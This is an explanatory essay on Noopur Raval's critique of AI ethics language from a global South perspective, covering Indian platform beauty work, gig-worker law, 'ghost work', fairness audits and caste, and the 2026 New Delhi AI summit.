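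The News Minute's *Pay to join, pay to work*, based on interviews with ten Urban Company beauticians in Mumbai, Delhi and Bangalore, reports strict limits on their choices. They could not cancel more than three auto-assigned bookings and had to work at least 70 weekend hours a month. Women who kept the more flexible option tended to get fewer jobs. Anyone whose rating fell below 4.7 out of 5 had to retrain, and one woman lost three days' work as a result. Another, in Delhi, said she kept about 600 rupees of a 2,400-rupee booking after paying for products, travel, commission and tax.

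Ten workers can't represent the whole company, and their union was campaigning against it at the time. A company spokesperson said it discusses changes with workers and gets their consent. Even so, the ten workers' experience differs sharply from that of the four women who had come and gone freely a few years earlier. Raval doesn't name the app in her account of the Bangalore study, so some of the difference may be between companies. But the later evidence suggests that she was describing terms a company can offer while it is recruiting, more than a lasting feature of app work. She noticed at the time that companies' urgent need for recruits helped the women.

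Anwar, Pal and Hui interviewed 19 Indian beauty workers for *Watched, but Moving*. They found that platform apps had disrupted the social controls that traditionally limited women's movement and access to work, but also managed the women closely through algorithms and company rules.

The finding about dignity also depends on who does the work. Members of the Nai caste, traditionally barbers, claim the first right to the trade and often run their own shops. DigiLabour's *Masculinities and Platform Labor in India* reports that a Nai association thinks serving customers at home through apps drags its members "back by centuries" and turns entrepreneurs into workers. The app's name gave the masseuse in Bangalore some protection, but for these men, working under it means a loss of standing. In *Men in beauty work and feminization of digital labor platforms*, Komarraju, Pathak-Shelat and colleagues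 (2025) criticize research that divides platform work into driving for men and care work for women, because it overlooks the history of beauty work in South Asia, where people have considered such work ritually impure.

Evidence from Bangladesh suggests that work can be prestigious even when workers are treated poorly. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'* (2025), Rahman and Sultana spent eight months with 34 people in Dhaka and Jashore, most of whom found online jobs such as labelling data or designing graphics through sites like Upwork and Fiverr. In poor communities where few people had much education, platform work counted as a prestigious technology job. The workers described low and unreliable pay, and algorithms that made them harder for clients to find if they were inactive.

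Rahman and Sultana recruited partly through training centres and required at least six months' experience, so their study probably missed people who were quickly disappointed by the work. Only six of the 34 participants were women. Still, the study supports Raval's claim that workers may see technology as a way to improve their social position. It also supports the Western critics' claim that flexibility has drawbacks, since a worker who takes time off may suffer for it later. Raval expected something like this, warning in her essay that algorithms would probably entrench informal workers' insecurity unless policymakers paid attention to local labour conditions.

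### Indian law on platform work

India's Parliament passed a Code on Social Security in 2020, but it took effect only on 21 November 2025. It allows for accident, life and disability insurance, health and maternity benefits, and old-age support. Platform companies must contribute 1–2% of their annual turnover, up to a ceiling of 5% of what they pay workers. In late October 2026 the government set up a national board to recommend schemes, but by 10 November it had not announced the contribution rate or start date, according to Business Standard.

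To qualify, a worker must work with one platform for at least 90 days in a financial year, or with several for at least 120. A woman who takes bookings two days a week, about 104 days a year, would qualify if she used one app all year, but not if she split her days equally between two. The rule therefore favours people whose work most resembles a steady job. Nitesh Kumar Das, a union organiser, objected that anyone who had an accident before reaching the threshold could be left without protection. He wants basic insurance to start when workers register.

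Telangana, the state whose capital is Hyderabad, has gone further. Business Standard's *Telangana gig workers' law goes beyond Centre's social security framework* (2026) describes rules, launched on 14 November, that put the state's April law into effect. The law includes a welfare fund to which companies contribute, covers pay, safety and complaints, and aims to protect workers from arbitrary dismissal and from companies' unilateral changes to their contracts. The Hyderabad beauticians had protested against roughly this kind of change, though it is too early to know whether the law would have helped them.

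These laws partly support Raval's criticism of campaigns to make platforms into full-time employers. She doubted that such campaigns would help much in a country where few people have formal jobs, and the national Code offers benefits without requiring a formal job. But Telangana's protections against dismissal and sudden changes of contract resemble those in European labour law. Some Indian lawyers also want workers to have employee status. Fidel Sebastian, of a legal aid foundation, told the reporters who interviewed the Urban Company beauticians that people who do regular, continuing work already count as employees under Indian law. Informality may affect how governments can deliver protections more than which protections workers want.

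### Invisible labour and "ghost work"

In her 2021 article "Interrupting Invisibility in a Global World", Raval calls "invisible work" an important way to understand the value of work and the well-being of workers, but she questions how people use the idea. According to *Tech Labor*, Avle and Fox's introduction to the article, she asks whose labour becomes invisible in a global technology workforce and whom talk of invisibility serves.

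The same work can be hidden from one person and obvious to another. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, take up Raval's question and give the example of workers in Madagascar who watch the feeds of supposedly AI-powered security cameras. A customer may think software is watching, but the workers and their managers know that people are. In Bangladesh, clients made some workers sign agreements that stopped them from showing finished work in their portfolios, so people who might have hired them next could not see it.

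Workers sometimes want to remain unseen. Raval found that low visibility let the Bangalore beauticians earn money without quarrels at home, although the company could track what they did. Some of the Bangladeshi workers posed as Americans to get jobs. They could lose work if they were made more visible, unless clients also stopped preferring Americans.

"Ghost work" is the best-known name for this kind of hidden labour. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri popularised it in a 2019 book about the people who label data, moderate content and do other small tasks behind AI and online services. Raval used the term herself that year in "Automating Informality", but by October 2021 she was more critical of it. ThinkND's *TEC Talks* (2021) summarises a public conversation in which she said the term suggests "low tech", undignified or exploitative work, and reflects ideas in the global North about who does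 such work, for example contractors in India.

Gray's definition partly answers this. In an account of a roundtable published by the Council on Foreign Relations, she says that ghost work means "not the work itself, but the work conditions" that hide a person's value from consumers. A skilled and well-respected job can therefore be ghost work. Rahman and Sultana, who are both Bangladeshi, built on the concept but changed the word to "ghostcrafting" to draw attention to workers' skill. Their participants were proud of their jobs, which supports Raval's worry about how the label sounds, but they also complained about lost credit, which is the problem Gray wanted a label for.

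The label can help workers if it leads people to ask who did the work and what they earned. It also helps scholars and journalists, who can present what many families in Dhaka already knew as a discovery. Williams and Miceli add that visibility alone isn't enough. They report that American contractors earned 15 dollars an hour for work on ChatGPT while Kenyans doing similar work for the same client earned less than two, a gap that publishing the figures didn't close.

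### Informal work in rich countries

Finn (2026), in *AI and the Informalization of the Global Workforce*, argues that the conditions Raval described may spread. He criticises research on AI and work for a "formalist bias", meaning that it neglects informality. Hidden informal workers already train AI systems, and he thinks AI may later separate economic growth from formal employment, making labour conditions that scholars associate with the South more common in the North. He also thinks governments and technology companies create informality together, punishing it when poor people practise it but celebrating it when companies do.

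There are a few signs of such a change. Jacobin's *AI Is Contributing to the Gigification of Work* (2026) describes founders who build rough versions of apps with AI, then look on Upwork for freelance engineers to fix the code quickly and cheaply. But this account comes from an interview with the owner of one consultancy, and programmers freelanced long before AI wrote code. Better evidence would be a rising share of informal work in rich countries' labour surveys, concentrated in occupations that use AI heavily.

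Finn extends Raval's argument by treating informality as central to the future of work. If he is right, researchers in Detroit will have reason to learn from studies of Delhi. This would weaken a simple contrast between North and South, which Raval didn't want to treat as fixed. In 2021 she called for a "decolonial cosmopolitan ethic", and Avle and Fox stress that similar working conditions exist across borders.

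Yet Raval had also objected to accounts that treat insecurity in poorer countries as a coming disaster for rich ones. Such accounts can present Indian workers mainly as a warning to Americans, and say little about how those workers manage or what they want. Finn's forecast could be read this way, although it starts from existing informal work. An American engineer who loses a salaried job and turns to Upwork may also lose health insurance and a pension. Narasimha had neither when he started driving for Ola, and he saw the app as an improvement on the building site. Even if the two workers end up with similar conditions, they may want different things from a government.

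## What the critique implies for fairness, harm and AI governance

In the October 2021 conversation where she questioned the term "ghost work", Raval also described how the language used for facial recognition changes with the customer. According to ThinkND's summary, it is described to schools in terms of attendance and good performance, and to police forces mainly in terms of surveillance. Raval linked this to the translation of technical terms into local languages such as Tamil.

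Babu's *The Power and Politics in Translation*, a Lexicon essay from the month before, gives more detail about Tamil. Babu analysed Tamil news coverage and found at least six phrases for facial recognition but no settled word. Some journalists had taken one of the phrases, "muga angeegaaram", from Google Translate. Its second word means recognition in the sense of a government recognising a charity, so the phrase wrongly suggests official approval. Babu's account of the police differs slightly from Raval's. In Chennai, officers and developers presented the technology as a friendly aid, and news stories concentrated on uses such as finding missing children. In both accounts, people hear what the system is for but little about how it works.

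Transparency usually means publishing code, accuracy figures or a notice. A parent in Chennai may be told, truthfully, that her child's school has an "attendance system" and still not know enough to object. She would need to know that the system recognises faces, who keeps the photographs and whether the police can search them. A regulator could require sellers to use the same name for the technology with every customer, which would cost far less than publishing the code.

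Someone would still have to choose the Tamil name. In 1998 Anna University published Tamil translations of more than 4,000 computing terms, prepared by nine engineers and three Tamil scholars. Babu admires the effort but wants policymakers and civil society groups to take part in future. Some of the choices are political. "Fairness" can be translated as *nyaayam* (justice) or *nadu-nilai* (neutrality), and a hiring program that ignores caste might be neutral without being just.

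### When a fairness test's assumptions fail

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) argued in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* that a test comparing a model's errors across groups relies on many assumptions. The five, who all worked at Google, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers with long experience of marginalised Indian communities. They presented the results at FAccT two months after Raval and Kak's call.

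They noted that tests of facial recognition had led to bans and moratoria in the United States partly because researchers could get data, companies were fairly responsive and journalists followed the story. Their interviewees reported problems with all three in India.

Statistical fairness tests assume that each record belongs to one person, but Indian women often borrow phones, and men often answer household surveys for them. One interviewee had studied women who expected credit scoring to be biased against women, so they took out loans in male relatives' names and repaid the loans themselves. The lender's records would attribute those repayments to men. An auditor who compared male and female borrowers would get a precise figure, but it wouldn't show how well women repay.

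Substitutes for missing information also tend to work poorly when applied in a different place. American researchers can often use a postcode as a rough guide to race or class, but many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. Owning a motorbike suggests wealth in a village but not in Mumbai. Attempts to fix the data can also go wrong. A company that supplied facial recognition to police in eight Indian states retrained a Western model on photographs of film stars, who are mostly fair-skinned.

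Interviewees also objected to double standards. They thought companies tested intrusive products on Indians and gave them few ways to complain. In one case, a driver refused a blind passenger's electronic payment and drove off, and the passenger had no way to report it. Automated welfare systems had removed the local officials who used to sort out problems. Yet trust in AI was high. In a 2019 international survey, Indians were the most likely to rate AI as exciting and mostly good for society.

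On this account, a system whose measured error rates are equal across groups can still harm a person, because the data leaves her out or because nobody will hear her complaint. Sambasivan and colleagues therefore warned that adapting only a model's fairness measures to India could be "window dressing". They wanted affected communities to help define the problems, and journalists, courts and campaigners to have enough access to challenge the solutions.

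They also suggested learning from India's constitutional quotas, known as reservations. These can conflict with "equal opportunity", a common American measure of fairness under which qualified people in each group should have the same chance. If 200 qualified people apply for 100 college places and 20 of them are Dalits (members of the castes at the bottom of the hierarchy), about 10 Dalits should get in under this measure. A quota of 15 places would give Dalits a 75% chance and everyone else about 47%. An auditor using the American measure would report this difference as bias, although Indian law intends it.

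The 36 interviewees were experts speaking about other people's experiences, and the researchers found some of them through personal contacts. Their accounts identify ways a fairness test can fail, but not how often each failure occurs. The finding about trust may be the least likely to last. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports a survey in Bangladesh in which participants worried about bias and wanted accountability and more control. But most were university students, who may be more sceptical than other people in Bangladesh.

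In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, since replaced by newer models, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Marginalised castes and minority religions made up a far smaller share of the characters than of the population in census figures. Asking for "a different" story helped only a little, and inconsistently. The study gives some support to the universalist view, since the familiar idea of fair representation worked well in India once researchers had looked up the castes by hand.

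Outside scrutiny is still scarce. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments across the global South in a decade, though Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. Their organisation, Eticas, audited a national system that scores 3.9 million children for welfare risks and concluded that it mostly detected poverty. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but it remains unpublished. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the main obstacle is money and want funders to require audits. Eticas would benefit from such a rule, but the count is still strikingly low.

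### Caste, human rights and existential risk in the Lexicon

Three of the Lexicon's essays, whose views are their authors' own, show how much a keyword can change.

In *AI-based policing*, Sonavane and Bej argue that caste shapes Indian police records themselves, whereas fairness tests usually treat it as one more category for comparing groups. Under the Criminal Tribes Act of 1871, British officials treated whole nomadic communities as criminals by birth. India repealed the Act in 1952, but police stations still keep registers of "habitual offenders", and in some cities most of the people listed come from the same communities. The police are now moving the registers into a national database.

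This comes closer to tracing an old category into modern data than Raval's own colonial examples do. In 2021, Sonavane and Bej wrote that the database could supply predictive policing systems, though this was still a prediction. They also admit that nobody has documented the full extent of the bias in the registers. But they make a strong case that the bias has no easy fix. Deleting caste from the data would leave ancestry, occupation and address, all of which can reveal it. Police also fail to record many crimes by members of dominant castes, so a model can't learn from those cases. Sonavane and Bej therefore ask whether predictive policing should exist at all.

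Gray, in *Critically Embracing Human Rights Frameworks in AI*, keeps the universal language of human rights but changes who gets to use it. Gray sees advantages in human rights law, including its broad idea of remedy. A company might only repair a biased system, whereas an effective remedy under human rights law should also stop the harm from happening again. But Gray worries that experts will take over. When they assess a system's likely effects, they may concentrate on harms they can calculate and overlook people who don't describe their troubles in the language of rights. Gray would rather treat human rights as claims that people can use against authority, for example to dispute a state's right to use biometric surveillance at all. Part of Gray's argument is that such claims are hard to turn into a compliance procedure.

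The most ambitious redefinition is of "existential risk", which normally covers events that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as a superintelligent AI escaping human control. In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Singh and Vale argue that a hazard's severity also depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are. They point to autonomous weapons, lost call-centre jobs and electronic waste, and claim that people in the South already face risks that are just as large and morally significant.

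Vulnerability is a useful addition, because the same event can be survivable in a rich country and disastrous in a poor one. The claim of equal magnitude is much weaker. Losing call-centre work could devastate families in Manila, but they could recover, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to recover. Singh and Vale also call AI catastrophes "far-off", which is a forecast and could be wrong. Their own reasoning implies that a catastrophe short of extinction caused by powerful AI would hit countries with weak hospitals and little welfare hardest, so people there would have a particular interest in preventing it. Raval's 2019 essays on data science and informal work don't discuss extinction risk or alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

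### Why Raval doubts accountability after the fact

An argument in Raval's essay on data science would make much auditing seem irrelevant. It starts from the historian Mark Poster's analysis of databases. A database breaks a person into fields, such as age, address and payment history, so that users can find and recombine the entries later. The entries don't need to add up to an accurate picture of the person. A missed phone bill might lower someone's credit score this year and count against her in a fraud check the next. Raval concludes that who you really are, and how little your "data double" resembles you, are "irrelevant concerns".

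Raval calls demands for accuracy or later accountability "somewhat futile" for three reasons. Each decision comes from a temporary combination of data and techniques, which the operator could have assembled in many other ways. The data and the program may have changed by the time an investigator analyzes the decision. Even if someone challenges the decision successfully, the database remains available to the next user for any purpose.

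But a database's purpose doesn't determine what matters to the people in it. A widow who loses her pension because a register lists her as dead needs an official with the power to correct that entry, not a faithful portrait of her. The same goes for someone who loses a job offer because a background check confused her with a stranger. Raval's argument works better for predictions, such as whether a person will commit a crime, because there is not yet a fact to record correctly.

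Accountability after the fact also exists outside the West. Sambasivan and colleagues describe *jan sunwais*, public hearings in which Indian villagers check official documents, partly to catch officials who steal public money.

A case from Buenos Aires supports both sides. The law allowed the city to use facial recognition only to look for people on a list of fugitives. Two civil society groups sued, and in 2022 court-ordered examinations showed that the system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount that the system was declared unconstitutional. Investigation after the fact therefore achieved a great deal. But the abuse was the kind Raval feared, since the database worked just as well for searches the law didn't allow. In Telangana, by contrast, Amnesty International tried to audit a government system that matches records across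 databases and couldn't get access.

Raval's argument therefore supports adding protections more than it supports giving up on appeals. An appeal helps someone who knows a decision has gone against her, while a rule against linking police and school records also protects children whose parents never find out that anyone searched for them.

### Three remedies

Raval proposes three remedies. The first, which she shares with Kak, is to redefine the field's vocabulary. In their launch announcement for the AI Now Institute, they hoped to show how familiar buzzwords could be "reinterpreted and re-tooled towards different ends". Second, in the GISWatch essay, she wants policymakers to consider data protection, innovation and employment together, with informal workers at the centre. Third, in the data science essay, she goes further and proposes "a politics of refusal" and the organising of data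 workers in the global South.

Redefining terms would be the easiest change for a regulator to make. It could require notices about facial recognition to name the technology in the reader's own language, or bias tests in India to cover caste. Policy for informal workers would be harder, because several ministries would have to cooperate and rights would have to be attached to the work instead of to an employment contract. A delivery rider could then see and contest the rating that decides her next job, whatever her legal status.

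Refusing a use of AI requires the power to ban it, however accurate it becomes. To organise, data workers need legal protection for their unions and a duty on clients to tell them what they are helping to build. Raval points out that people who label training data may be contributing to police surveillance tools without knowing it. Because the client is often in another country, a regulator in India or Kenya may struggle to enforce such a duty alone.

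The remedies can conflict. Once a regulator has defined "fair" predictive policing, a police force can claim to have achieved it, which makes a ban harder to win. Raval saw a similar danger in 2019, when she doubted that repurposing "the master's tools" would be enough. She was writing about technologies, but a word like "fair" can also keep serving those who controlled it before.

Policy for informal workers conflicts with refusal in a different way. A government that wants to insure people without employers has to know who they are and roughly how much they work, which usually means building another register. Raval criticised development agencies for similar data collection. Legally limiting the register to insurance would reduce the danger, but officials may ignore such limits, as they did in Buenos Aires.

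Even the two halves of the third remedy can conflict. A union of data workers will probably want better pay and steadier contracts, and a ban could end some of its members' jobs. *New AI lexicon* (2021), the Lexicon's essay on labour, argues that AI can't be "responsible" unless its makers care for the livelihoods of the workers in developing countries who make it possible. Raval gives no general rule for deciding which systems to refuse and which to improve. One possible test the essays suggest is whether the affected people want the service at all. For example, pensioners want to receive their pensions, but few people want to be listed on a register of habitual offenders.

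### The India AI Impact Summit

In February 2026 New Delhi hosted the fourth in a series of global AI summits, the first held in the global South (Nolan 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The official messaging included a promise to "give voice to the Global South". A month earlier, the AI Now Institute had objected that such language treats very different countries as a single actor. India, Rwanda and Nigeria were competing for investment, and India was exporting its own software platforms to other countries in the South. The institute also argued that governments were using the label to offer their populations to AI companies as customers and sources of data. Raval and Kak's own use of "global South" is open to the first objection, but hardly to the second.

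The summit's declaration doesn't contain the phrase or the words "fairness", "transparency" or "accountability", but it uses "voluntary" ten times. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration with the endorsements of 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund.

Before the summit, the AI Now Institute, the Aapti Institute and the podcast Computer Says Maybe recorded twelve interviews about words they thought governments and companies had taken over. The method resembles the Lexicon's, although the organisers' opening and closing essays don't cite it. The main difference is that Raval and Kak questioned the vocabulary of critical scholars in 2021, while the interviews examined the language of officials and companies, who were using much of that same vocabulary by 2026.

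In the declaration, for example, "human capital" means training, AI literacy and "reskilling" for a future economy. In Computer Says Maybe's *Lingo Bingo at the India AI Summit*, Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labellers Association, treats it as part of AI's supply chain. That draws attention to people who already work on AI, and whose most urgent need may be better pay. Grohmann, whose research on Brazil challenged the idea of a new gig economy, discusses "sovereignty" and its many competing definitions.

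The summit suggests that better words alone will not be enough. Deshmukh and Samdub (2026), in *Beyond Impact Lingo*, complain that organisers used the right words for the wrong conversations. "Democratizing" AI, for instance, meant widening access to it, with little discussion of who controls it. They would still rather reframe such words than abandon them, and recommend asking what a term meant ten or fifty years ago, much as Williams did in *Keywords*. They also want critics to demand evidence for each promise, but a voluntary declaration obliges nobody to provide it.

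The declaration offers informal workers even less. It doesn't mention their pay, insurance or contracts, whereas India's social security code, despite its gaps, at least requires platforms to contribute money. Labour ministries and parliaments may be better places than summits to pursue Raval's second remedy. On refusal, the declaration names no use of AI that governments should ban. The AI Now Institute asked whether campaigners should engage with the summit at all, and Deshmukh and Samdub found more concrete resistance in local campaigns against data centres in Chile, Canada and several American states.

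It would be unfair to expect much regulation from a text that both China and the United States endorsed. The critics also give too little credit to the official wish for cheaper access to AI. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, studied eight non-profit services in seven countries, including one that gives health advice to about 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. From 17 interviews with developers and specialists, they concluded that people who could adapt and check the systems mattered more than technical expertise alone. They didn't interview users, and two of the four researchers had helped to develop some of the services, so the study can't show how much patients or farmers gained. But it suggests that governments seeking wider access should pay for health workers, translators and field staff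 as well as computing power.
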